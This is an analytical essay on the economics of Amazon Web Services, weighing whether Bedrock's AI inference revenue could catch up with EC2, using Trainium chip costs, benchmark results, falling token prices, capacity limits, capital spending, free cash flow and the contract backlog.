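Jassy said on the October call that tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, and they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined, Millward reported. Two-thirds of the agents they deployed over those four quarters were therefore at most three months old at the end of September.

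Neither figure measures how much customers spend, how many tasks their agents complete, or how many agents are still running. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a developer tests a research agent that runs 100 sessions and makes 3,000 web searches a month. The searches fall within a free allowance, and connecting the agent to the search tool costs 2 cents. That developer presumably counts as an AgentCore customer, just like a bank with a million sessions a month. The number of agents is also a poor measure of work, because a company can split one large agent into ten small ones.

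On the working estimates, the gap between Bedrock and EC2 is $65 billion a year. At the claims agent's price of 79 cents a task, Bedrock would need about 82 billion more such tasks a year, or 225 million a day, to reach EC2's present size. If 30,000 companies shared them equally, each would run about 7,500 a day. A large insurer or bank might do that, but most companies do not have nearly that many claims or similar cases.

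Most companies still seem far from this. Jassy said in October that enterprises were very early in using inference at scale, and CloudZero found in May that AI made up a tiny share of the median company's cloud bill. Both are indirect evidence, and the CloudZero figure predates the third-quarter rise in deployments. The share of deployed agents that companies still use after six months would be a better test than the number they launch.

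### Jassy's flywheel

Jassy argues that agents will help all of AWS grow. On the October call, he described a flywheel, a process in which each part speeds up the next. Customers put their applications and data in AWS and run inference close to that data. They then buy more computing, storage and networking for agents' tools and further model training. Some of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

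The insurer, for example, already keeps its policies and past claims in AWS, so it might build its claims agent there. The agent would then query the database, store its records and run code, all of which can add to the insurer's bill for core services. If the agent works well, the insurer would have a reason to move more of its data to AWS for other agents to use.

The argument is weakest where it links data to Bedrock. Even at its longest, the claims agent's record is only 40,000 tokens, or perhaps 160 kilobytes of text, which is smaller than many photographs. The harness could easily send that to a model on another company's machines. The harness benefits more than any other part of the agent from being near the data, because it makes all the queries. Companies may still prefer Bedrock because they have already approved AWS's security and billing, but keeping their data on AWS does not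 technically require them to use it.

Bedrock can also run in customers' own data centers. Since 2 December, Amazon has offered Claude through Bedrock on machines that AWS installs and operates there. Amazon aims this service at governments and regulated companies that have to keep certain data on their premises. Bedrock could grow this way even if that data never moved to AWS's data centers.

Olsavsky's remark in July and the recent faster growth in core services are better evidence for the link between AI and core computing. But Jassy also said customers were moving mainframes and other old systems to AWS, so agents may be responsible for only part of that growth.

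The flywheel both helps and hinders the forecast, because agents add to EC2's revenue as well as Bedrock's. In the earlier case, Bedrock doubles every year, EC2 grows by 25% a year on its own, and Bedrock catches up in about 3.6 years. If Bedrock's growth comes from agents like the insurer's, EC2 gains very little and that date hardly changes. In the coding example with three tasks on Claude Opus 5, EC2 receives 36 cents for every dollar that goes to Bedrock. If all of Bedrock's growth were like that, catching up would take about 4.5 years. The further training that Jassy mentioned could add to EC2's lead, since companies that train models mostly rent machines.

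How AWS accounts for Claude sales could matter much more. If AWS counts only a 16% fee on those sales as revenue, the same coding session brings in about 47 cents for Bedrock and 87 cents for EC2. A boom in coding agents would then increase AWS's total revenue but widen EC2's lead over Bedrock.

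## Amazon's chips and the price of a token

Agents could multiply the number of tokens Bedrock processes. The value of that growth to AWS depends on what a token costs to produce and what customers pay for it, and both are falling. Amazon's own chips help lower the cost. The falling price is the main reason to doubt that token growth will turn into revenue growth.

### What a token costs to produce

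The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = cost of running a chip for an hour / millions of tokens the chip processes in that hour

Most of the hourly cost comes from buying the chip and the equipment around it. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $50,000. In the shareholder letter Amazon published earlier in 2026, Jassy put the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years. The purchase works out to $1.14 an hour over five years, or $0.95 over six. If newer chips made this one worthless after three years, it would cost $1.90 an hour. Electricity adds 16 cents an hour, assuming the chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that sits idle half the time costs nearly twice as much per token as one in constant use.

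The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on both calculation and memory. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that a model handles a request in two stages. It processes the prompt during prefill, which takes a lot of calculation, and writes the answer during decode, when the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares chips on calculation speed, memory and the links between chips.

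Amazon's Ergo shows why memory matters so much. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes half a byte, generating one token requires reading 27.5 gigabytes from memory. A Trainium3 chip can read 4.9 terabytes a second, so one chip could generate at most 178 tokens a second for a single customer.

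The chip can produce far more tokens in total if it works on many requests at once, because each time it reads the model's parameters, it can use them for several customers' tokens. The benefit is limited because different tokens need different parameters and each conversation takes up its own memory. Customers also wait longer for each token when more of them share the chip.

Ergo's parameters would fill 550 gigabytes, and a Trainium3 chip holds 144, so AWS has to spread the model over several chips. Spreading it over even more chips can lower costs. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a model divided into 256 specialized parts called experts. Each chip holds 32 experts when the model runs on eight chips, but only four when it runs on 64, which lets the chip process many more tokens per expert. Software can also lower costs by having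 the model propose several tokens at once and then check them. In one configuration of Nvidia's GB300 system, this cut the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a GB300 chip costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own and run. It also gives the measured cost of running Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which the table lists at three speeds. The last column is $2.31 divided by the cost per million tokens, then by 3,600 seconds.

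| Speed for each user | Requests at once | Cost per million tokens | Implied tokens per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 tokens a second | about 50 | $0.036 | about 17,800 |
| 181 tokens a second | about 35 | $0.050 | about 12,800 |
| 226 tokens a second | about 29 | $0.065 | about 9,900 |

Making the answers two-thirds faster raises the cost of a token by about 80%, because fewer requests share the machine.

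These costs are far below Bedrock's prices, but the two are hard to compare. The test counts every token, including input, and the machine reads most of that input from a cache. The insurer's short letters would cost more per token. The figures also leave out profit, idle time and the cost of developing the model.

### Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4

Jassy says in his letter that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. Price-performance is the amount of work a chip does per dollar, so a 30% improvement makes the same work 23% cheaper. If both claims hold for the same work, Trainium3 does it for 41% to 45% less than the GPUs Amazon compared with Trainium2. But Jassy doesn't name those GPUs or the work they did, and Nvidia has since released newer ones.

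Garman described Trainium4 in a December speech that Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reproduced in part.

| Chip | Amazon's claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | About 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs | Largely sold out by early 2026 |
| Trainium3 | 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2 | Shipping since the start of 2026 and nearly fully subscribed within months |
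| Trainium4 | Ten times Trainium3's calculation speed in a 4-bit format, five times its memory speed and twice its memory | AWS expects the first systems in production in the second half of 2027 |

Customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4's supply when Jassy wrote the letter. Amazon has not said what the chip will cost, so its price-performance is unknown. Assuming memory speed limits how fast chips generate tokens, a chip with five times the memory speed would produce cheaper tokens only if it cost less than about five times as much to run.

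AWS also has a faster version of its current system, Trainium3SR, which has been in limited preview since 1 December. It pairs Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a second chip that handles decode and keeps data in very fast on-chip memory. According to Dotson, Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. The extra speed could appeal to people waiting for a coding agent, though the announcement doesn't include a cost per token.

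Jassy also writes in the letter that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium. In October 2025 he had said that most Bedrock tokens already ran on Trainium, but that only a small number of very large customers were using the chip. Both can be true because Bedrock's customers don't choose which chip they use. AWS could move Claude to Trainium, and every Bedrock customer's requests to Claude would then run on it.

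Amazon has not given the exact share or broken it down by model. Most of Bedrock's customers use Claude, which Anthropic already runs on Trainium2 and Trainium3, so the statement may mainly reflect Anthropic's models rather than the whole catalogue. A majority of tokens could also bring in less than half of Bedrock's revenue.

### Outside tests of Trainium3

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis added Trainium3 to AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions on different chips. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced the benchmark in August because long, multi-step tasks had come to dominate inference. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's first data came from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens.

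Trainium3 did about twice as much work per dollar as the GB300 when running GLM 5.2 and 5.3. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 an hour, which would make a GB300 2.2 times as expensive. Dividing Trainium3's lead by 2.2 gives the work one Trainium3 chip does relative to one GB300.

| Speed for each user | Trainium3's work per dollar, compared with GB300 | Implied work per chip, compared with GB300 |
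|---|---|---|
| About 140 tokens a second | 1.98 times | 90% |
| About 190 tokens a second | 2.18 times | 99% |
| About 250 tokens a second | 2.28 times | 104% |
| About 350 tokens a second | 2.01 times | 91% |

The two chips do roughly the same amount of work, and Trainium3 leads because it is cheaper. This probably explains why EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives a lead of only 4% in its headline. The larger lead depends on SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each chip costs to own, which are not the prices AWS customers pay.

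The test is not fully independent. Amazon submitted the results, and SemiAnalysis calls them a preview that may change. SemiAnalysis's own account, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), thanks Trainium's engineers for helping to validate the experiments. But the measured advantage is large enough that Amazon's more modest claims look plausible, at least for this kind of work.

Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At peak performance, nine in ten requests received their first token within 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. If each of an agent's 20 calls had that extra delay, the agent would take 54 seconds longer. The insurer would hardly notice this when processing claims overnight, but a programmer watching a coding agent would notice it.

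Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every chip except Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, on work per dollar. Faisal reported that in Nvidia's own results, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Nvidia has also published preview results showing up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt.

Garman gave a much smaller figure, saying AWS's Vera Rubin machines have 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 machines. If that held for AgentX, a Vera Rubin chip would do about 2.5 times the work of a Trainium3 chip. It would then have to cost about 80 cents an hour, less than Trainium3, to produce 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. The two figures therefore probably describe different kinds of work. By Garman's figure, Vera Rubin would be cheaper per token than Trainium3 only if it cost less than about $2.60 an hour.

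Google has a similar advantage with its own chips, called TPUs. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that in a September test with simpler requests, Google's latest TPU did up to 50% more work per dollar than two of Nvidia's chips. By November, SemiAnalysis was giving a single range for TPUs and Trainium, 1.2 to 2.5 times the work per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. AWS can therefore undercut a company that depends on Nvidia, but may have no cost advantage over Google, which also sells Claude and OpenAI's models.

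### Moving software from Nvidia chips

A cheap chip is of little use to a company whose software won't run on it. Most AI developers use PyTorch, and for years they have run it on Nvidia chips through Nvidia's software, CUDA. To use Trainium, they had to go through an extra layer called PyTorch/XLA. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes this layer as a major deterrent. Developers had to add special markers throughout their code, replace the standard tools for dividing work between chips, and relearn how to write a training program.

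AWS has since made the change much easier with TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch run directly on Trainium. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that AWS had released it as open-source software and that developers could use existing PyTorch code without rewriting it. Chen and Patel largely support this. At a high level, a developer only has to replace "cuda" with "neuron" where the program chooses a chip. SemiAnalysis's engineers used Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they ran into a couple of bugs and found the software "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity.

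The difficulty is greater for training than for inference. Researchers constantly change the design of the models they train, and each change may need a feature that Trainium's software lacks. A finished model changes less often, so engineers can adapt it once and run it for months.

This gives Bedrock an advantage over EC2. A customer who rents a Trainium machine has to make the software work, but AWS and the model maker do that for Bedrock's customers. The insurer can benefit from Trainium without employing anyone who knows how to program it. AWS can also move a Bedrock model between Trainium and Nvidia chips as supply and costs change, provided the answers stay good.

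### Higher margins or lower prices

Jassy writes in his letter that at scale, Trainium should save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. He says it should also give Amazon an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" over using other companies' chips for inference. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so if the advantage were 400 basis points, AWS would keep an extra $4 of operating profit on every $100 of inference revenue. On the working estimate of $15 billion in annual revenue for Bedrock, that would be $600 million a year.

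SemiAnalysis's cost estimates suggest a larger saving. Suppose customers pay AWS $100 for some tokens, and the Nvidia chips that produce them cost AWS $40. If Trainium does the same work for half as much, AWS can keep the $20 it saves, pass it on to customers, or split it with them.

| | Nvidia chips | Trainium, same price | Trainium, price cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $80 |
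| Cost of the chips | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Left for other costs and profit | $60 | $80 | $60 |

If Amazon kept the whole saving, its margin would rise by 20 percentage points, or 2,000 basis points, which is far more than Jassy's figure. Amazon may expect to pass on much of the saving, or it may have based the figure on an older chip or a smaller share of costs. According to Millward, Jassy told investors in October that owning the chip gives both customers and AWS a cost advantage, which suggests that they share the saving.

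A price cut would make it harder for Bedrock to catch up with EC2 unless customers bought enough extra tokens to make up for it. In the last column, they would have to buy 25% more for revenue to return to $100. AWS would then have $75 left after paying for the chips, so the cut would be worthwhile, but Bedrock's revenue would be no higher than before.

AWS also has limited freedom to cut prices. Anthropic sets the price of Claude, and OpenAI's models cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI. AWS can mainly offer lower prices on its own models and on open-weight ones, which bring in little money. Who benefits from running Claude on Trainium depends on what Anthropic pays AWS for the computing, which is undisclosed. AWS also has little reason to cut prices while its chips sell out. Renting older Trainium machines for short periods cost more in the third quarter than in the first half of the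 year, 鲍 reported. That increase supports Amazon's assumption that a chip can earn money for five or six years, though the shortage may not last that long.

### Graviton and the rest of the chip business

Amazon's chip business includes Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, which handles networking and security for EC2 machines. The business's run rate grew from over $20 billion at the time of Jassy's letter to over $25 billion in the second quarter. Coverage of the October call doesn't include a newer total, but Jassy said the business was still growing by triple-digit percentages. Customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had each grown more than twentyfold in a year.

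Jassy also wrote that the chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it were a separate company. The figure is higher because a chip company records the full price when it sells a chip, while AWS collects rent for years. The $50 billion includes sales to AWS, so it does not mean that Amazon is missing out on $30 billion a year.

Graviton mostly helps EC2. Amazon introduced this general-purpose processor in 2018, and the letter says that it has up to 40% better price-performance than rival processors and that 98% of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use it extensively. (In July, Millward gave the same share for Graviton5, the latest version, probably by mistake.) Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and AWS refused both. The backlog of orders for the previous version doubled in a quarter even after Graviton5 came out. Agents run much of their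 code on processors like these, so Graviton's success makes it harder for Bedrock to become as big as EC2.

In October, Jassy said customers using Amazon's chips had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Amazon has not explained how it calculated that figure. If those customers would otherwise have rented more expensive machines from AWS, some of the saving is revenue AWS gave up. AWS presumably expects to gain more business in return.

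### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon plans to make Trainium available outside AWS in late 2027. Jassy said customers had kept asking for this. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that the announcement did not give a price, an exact date or the names of any customers.

Amazon had already separated its chip unit, Annapurna Labs, from AWS. Since December 2025, the unit has belonged to an organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than Garman. Xie and colleagues say the unit has its own profit-and-loss accounts. They expect it to have a strong case for selling both Trainium and Graviton because rival chip companies charge such large markups.

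Bedrock could lose some of its advantage as a result. A rival cloud company could buy Trainium chips, install an open-weight model such as Ergo and sell tokens at a similar cost. Amazon would make money on the chips, but Bedrock would get none of the token sales. EC2 could also lose business if a laboratory that now rents Trainium machines from AWS bought its own. Laboratories probably rent far more Trainium capacity directly than Bedrock's customers use, so outside chip sales might hurt EC2 more than Bedrock.

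Outside sales could also help AWS. More developers would write software for Trainium, and Amazon could spread the cost of designing each chip over more buyers. Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to sell Trainium3. Trainium4 should reach AWS at about the time these sales begin, so AWS could still have a better chip than its new competitors.

### Falling prices and Bedrock's revenue

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, answering a question on a test of PhD-level science at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

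Better chips account for only part of such a fall. Developers also make smaller models that match older, larger ones, and engineers find ways to get more from the same machines. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that the cost of running one DeepSeek model had fallen 56% on an Nvidia B300 since a test on 2 October, and 40% on an AMD chip since 12 October.

If prices fell as fast as Epoch estimates, and Bedrock's customers kept doing the same kind of work at the same quality, they would have to do 13 times as much each year to keep revenue steady and 26 times as much to double it. This is the strongest reason not to treat the nearly 17-fold rise in Bedrock's tokens as a rise in sales.

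But the average price of a token on Bedrock probably falls more slowly than that, because many customers use the savings to move to a better model. Suppose every customer pays $10 per million tokens for the best model. A year later, a new model of the same quality costs $0.77, and a better one costs $10. If customers use the cheap model for 70% of their tokens and the better one for 30%, the average price is $3.54. That is a fall of 65%, while the price of the original quality has fallen by 92%.

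Many customers on Databricks' gateway did choose quality over price, moving to Claude Opus 5.5 although a far cheaper model completed as many of the coding tasks. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' AI spending grew 5.4-fold in a year, which suggests that usage has so far grown much faster than prices have fallen. Lower prices encourage some of that growth. The insurer might use its agent only for complicated cases at 79 cents a claim, but at 6 cents it could check every claim, or run the agent three times on each one and compare the results.

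Some changes work in the other direction. If good enough models become very cheap, customers may stop paying for the best. Agents also reread so much cached text that the average price per token can fall even when no listed price changes.

Bedrock's revenue is the number of tokens it sells multiplied by their average price. Both scenarios below start from the working estimate of $15 billion in revenue and assume that token volume grows fivefold every year. The average price falls by only 60% a year in the first scenario, because enough customers move to better models, and by 75% in the second, because more of them choose cheap ones. EC2's revenue starts at $80 billion and grows by 25% a year.

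| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, compared with now | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Average price if it falls 60% a year | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Bedrock's revenue | $15 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| Average price if it falls 75% a year | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Bedrock's revenue | $15 billion | $19 billion | $23 billion | $29 billion |
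| EC2's revenue | $80 billion | $100 billion | $125 billion | $156 billion |

If the price per token falls by 60% a year, Bedrock's revenue doubles annually and catches up with EC2's in about 3.6 years, as in the earlier calculation. If the price falls by 75% a year, Bedrock's revenue grows at the same rate as EC2's and never catches up, even though Bedrock processes 125 times as many tokens after three years. To double its revenue annually with prices falling that fast, Bedrock would need to process eight times as many tokens each year as the year before.

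AWS also has to lower its costs as fast as its prices to protect its profit margin. If Trainium4 produced five times as many tokens as Trainium3 for the same hourly cost, each token would cost 80% less. The two generations are almost two years apart, and a price that fell by 60% a year would fall by 84% in two years, so the new chip would not quite be enough without better software or smaller models.

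## Capacity, capital spending and the investors' response

AWS can sell only as many tokens as its machines can produce, however low the price falls. Millward reported that Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. AWS must pay for much of this capacity long before the capacity brings in any revenue, and Bedrock competes for it with AI laboratories that sign contracts worth $100 billion or more.

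### How fast AWS adds machines

Installing one accelerator every 14 seconds adds up to about 2.25 million a year. If each uses 2 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, a year's installations need 4.5 gigawatts. AWS added only 3.9 gigawatts for all its services in 2025, according to Amazon. AWS is probably adding power faster than it did in 2025, unless its average chip uses well under 2 kilowatts.

Jassy expects AWS to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, and said in July that the work was on schedule, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Measured from the end of 2025, capacity would grow 41% a year, close to the revenue growth he forecasts for AWS.

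If Bedrock's revenue doubles every year, it will quadruple in the two years that AWS's power capacity takes to double. Bedrock would then need twice its present share of the power, twice as much revenue per kilowatt, or a combination, such as about 41% more of each. Newer chips produce more tokens per kilowatt, but falling token prices cancel some of that gain.

By a rough calculation, AWS could install enough chips for Bedrock to match EC2's present size, but it would have to give Bedrock a large share of them. If Bedrock takes in an average of $2 an hour for every chip it uses, about twice what SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium3 chip costs to own, each chip brings in $17,520 a year. Bedrock would then need 3.7 million more chips to close the $65 billion gap with EC2. That is every chip AWS installs in 20 months at the current rate, or 55% of its new accelerators over three years. At $4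 an hour, the three-year share would be 27%.

Local opposition could slow data center construction. On the venture capital firm a16z's podcast in October, Jassy dismissed complaints about water, saying golf courses use 200 times as much as Amazon's data centers. He also said the company runs its backup generators for only about ten hours a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). Neither point addresses concerns about the electricity supply, which AWS needs to expand.

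### Who gets the machines

In the same interview, Jassy said that AWS had sold out its capacity for 2026, nearly all of it for 2027 and much of it for 2028. He added that AWS always reserves some capacity for on-demand customers. On the October call, he said AWS could see its largest deals, for hundreds of megawatts or more, into 2029, and was also saving "a fair bit of capacity".

He did not give the size of this reserve, which matters a great deal to Bedrock because customers who pay by the token don't book machines in advance. AWS has to hold some for them or risk running short. If a laboratory rents a chip for five years, Bedrock usually can't use it to serve its own customers, though some of the machines that Anthropic pays for could be running Claude for them.

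Suppose AWS can rent a chip to a laboratory for five years at $2 an hour. It will receive $87,600, however much the laboratory uses the chip. If AWS uses the chip for Bedrock instead, it earns $4 for every hour the chip is busy and nothing when it is idle, so the chip has to be busy half the time to match the rent. But if falling token prices reduce what a busy chip earns by 20% a year, it has to be busy 74% of the time over the five years. The laboratory's contract also removes the risk that demand will be lower than expected.

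AWS turned down two large customers that wanted all its Graviton capacity, which suggests it would also reserve some accelerators for Bedrock. A shortage would still mean slower answers or rejected requests for Bedrock's customers, and those on the cheap Flex tier already have no guarantee of capacity. Amazon's figures for Bedrock's token volume presumably count only the tokens Bedrock processed, so they don't show how much more it could have sold with more capacity.

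Jassy describes demand for AI as a barbell, with AI labs that use enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies that use AI to save money on jobs such as customer service and fraud detection at the other. The applications that companies already run are in the middle, and most of them use little AI. Jassy expects this group to become the largest, and told a16z that nearly all existing business applications would use inference heavily in five to seven years. He also said inference was still about ten times too expensive.

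If he is right, much of the demand that could make Bedrock as large as EC2 will arrive between 2031 and 2033. Five-year contracts that start now will expire at about the same time. AWS could then move those machines to Bedrock, though by then they would be near the end of their useful lives. The data centers and their power connections would be more valuable than the machines, because AWS could fill them with new chips.

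### Paying before the money comes in

AWS pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. Jassy explained on the July call that spending on a data center starts about two years before AWS can put servers in it, while AWS buys the servers and networking equipment only a few months before they go into service. If demand weakens, AWS can therefore cancel or delay the equipment purchases, but it cannot recover what it has already spent on the building.

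Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, compared with $128 billion in 2025. Most of it is for AWS, but D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that the total also covers robots and satellites. The total is likely to exceed AWS's revenue for the year. Spending rose from $53.1 billion in the second quarter to $75.9 billion in the third, and Jassy expects "meaningfully more" in 2027.

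If a chip and its share of the server and network cost $50,000, as assumed earlier, installing chips at the October rate for a year would cost about $113 billion. That is roughly half of Amazon's capital expenditure, which seems plausible given how much Amazon also spends on buildings, ordinary servers and warehouses.

Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, has fallen sharply. Fortune (2026) reported the June figures in the table, and Amazon published the September ones.

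| Twelve months ending | Amazon's free cash flow |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | $18.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $14.8 billion |
| June 2026 | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations in the year to September, even though that cash rose 29% to $168.3 billion. Purchases of property and equipment, after incentives and sales of old assets, rose 82%, or $94.8 billion, to about $211 billion.

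Jassy argues this is a normal result of fast growth. In July, he said servers and networking equipment earn back their cost in a little less than three years on average. The next table assumes that AWS buys $100 of servers in the first year and that each purchase returns 35% of its cost in each of the following five years. It excludes the cost of the buildings.

| Year | Cash flow if purchases stay flat | If purchases grow 20% a year | If purchases grow 40% a year |
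|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | −$65 | −$85 | −$105 |
| 3 | −$30 | −$67 | −$112 |
| 4 | $5 | −$45 | −$122 |
| 5 | $40 | −$19 | −$136 |
| 6 | $75 | $12 | −$155 |

Every server in the table is a good investment, returning about 22% a year. But if purchases keep growing faster than 22% a year, cash flow never turns positive, because the new servers always cost more than the old ones bring in. Negative free cash flow is therefore consistent with Jassy's account, but it does not show that he is right, because an unprofitable investment would also produce negative cash flow in its early years.

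Jassy said in July that revenue would "at some point" grow faster than capital expenditure. AWS might manage that while still growing by 40% a year if each new generation of chips does much more work per dollar. Until then, Amazon can fund this spending with cash from its stores, advertising and older cloud services.

### The backlog and the two large laboratories

The best evidence that AWS will find customers for its new capacity is its backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet earned. The figures below come from MarketBeat, Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Millward and 鲍, in order of date.

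| Quarter | Backlog |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $200 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $244 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $496 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $578 billion |

The latest backlog equals more than three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Jassy called it diversified, and Amazon made new agreements in the third quarter with customers including Meta, Salesforce, Verizon and NATO. But two customers probably account for a large part of the backlog. OpenAI has committed to spend more than $100 billion and Anthropic at least $110 billion. If Amazon counts both commitments in full, they make up about 36% of the backlog, minus whatever the two companies have already used. The commitments also equal 63% of the backlog's growth since the end of 2025.

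Both laboratories have also promised to use several gigawatts of Trainium. At 2 kilowatts a chip, each gigawatt is 500,000 chips, or about as much as AWS installs in total in 12 weeks. The backlog is better evidence for EC2's growth than for Bedrock's, because laboratories mostly rent machines. Anthropic's commitment averages $11 billion a year, about 14% of the working estimate of EC2's revenue. Bedrock gets some of the backlog too, because ordinary companies can spend their AWS commitments on it.

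Amazon has invested in both laboratories. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reported from Anthropic's filing that Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. One objection is that Amazon is giving its customers money to spend at AWS, which makes demand look stronger than it is.

Amazon's full $33 billion is large enough to matter, since it would cover 30% of Anthropic's commitment, or three years of average payments. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it at AWS, Amazon's free cash flow counts the payment but not the investment, because the payment adds to cash from operations and the investment is not capital expenditure.

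But Anthropic no longer needs Amazon's money to pay its AWS bill. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is an annual run rate of $68 billion, about six times its average yearly payment to AWS, and most of that revenue comes from customers other than Amazon. The objection was stronger when Anthropic was small, and it may still apply to OpenAI, depending on how much of its AWS bill OpenAI can pay from its sales.

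A greater risk is that Anthropic has promised too much to too many suppliers. Herrera reports that it has committed at least $389.9 billion to computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and others. Its contract with Amazon requires it to pay regardless of how much computing it uses, but that doesn't guarantee it will have the money. If Anthropic's growth stalled, AWS could lose Anthropic's payments for computing, Bedrock could lose sales of its most popular models, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic could fall in value at the same time.

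The stake in Anthropic already makes Amazon's profits harder to interpret. Net income fell slightly in the third quarter, to $20.7 billion, even though operating income rose 61%. The main reason was that net income a year earlier had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on the stake.

### Testing Jassy's case for the spending

Jassy's claim that servers break even in under three years excludes the cost of the data center building. Suppose AWS spends $40 on a building for every $100 of servers, and the servers bring in $35 a year after running costs. The servers pay for themselves in 2.9 years, but the servers and building together take four. Since AWS starts paying for the building two years before it opens, it recovers all its money about six years after its first payment.

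The length of time the servers last then makes a large difference.

| Life of the servers | Cash they bring in | Left after paying for the servers | Left after also paying for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $105 | $5 | −$35 |
| 4 years | $140 | $40 | $0 |
| 5 years | $175 | $75 | $35 |
| 6 years | $210 | $110 | $70 |

Jassy expects a data center to last more than 30 years, so it could hold five or six generations of servers, and only the first would have to pay for the building. On the figures above, the first generation would bring in $35 more than it cost, and each later generation with a five-year life would bring in $75 more. These later profits depend on strong demand in the 2030s and beyond, which no contract signed today guarantees.

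Jassy's best answer to doubts about chip lifetimes is that AWS now rents out most of its AI capacity for at least five years. An AI lab that has signed such a contract has to keep paying for the old chips even if much better ones appear. These contracts protect AWS's investment in machines for EC2 more than in those for Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who pays by the token can switch to a cheaper service at any time, and AWS bears the loss if its older chips can no longer produce tokens at a competitive price.

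The recent premium on older Trainium machines may not outlast the shortage. Jassy said in October that AWS's long-term economics do not depend on scarcity. No one can test that claim until supply catches up, which he does not expect before 2028.

Long contracts also leave AWS exposed to rising costs. Jassy said in July that prices stay the same for the length of an agreement, and only new agreements reflect the higher cost of parts such as memory. Memory was the main reason Amazon raised its spending forecast by $20 billion. If the full $20 billion went on servers that would otherwise have cost $100 billion, and AWS had already fixed its prices, breaking even would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9. Jassy gave his figure of just under three years on the same call, so it may already include the increase.

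Amazon spreads the cost of a server over its expected life, recording part of it each year as depreciation. If $120 billion of this year's capital expenditure goes on chips, servers and networking equipment, depreciation is $20 billion a year over six years, $24 billion over five, and $40 billion over three. The $20 billion difference between six years and three equals 28% of AWS's annual operating profit at its third-quarter rate, from one year's purchases alone.

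So far, depreciation has not hurt AWS's profitability. AWS's operating income was $17.8 billion in the third quarter, or 39% of revenue, compared with about 35% a year earlier. Jassy said that margins on AI were improving quickly and were higher than those on core services had been at a similar stage. But AWS has only just begun to record depreciation on its newest equipment and has recorded none on data centers still under construction, so the margin does not yet reflect the full cost of the expansion.

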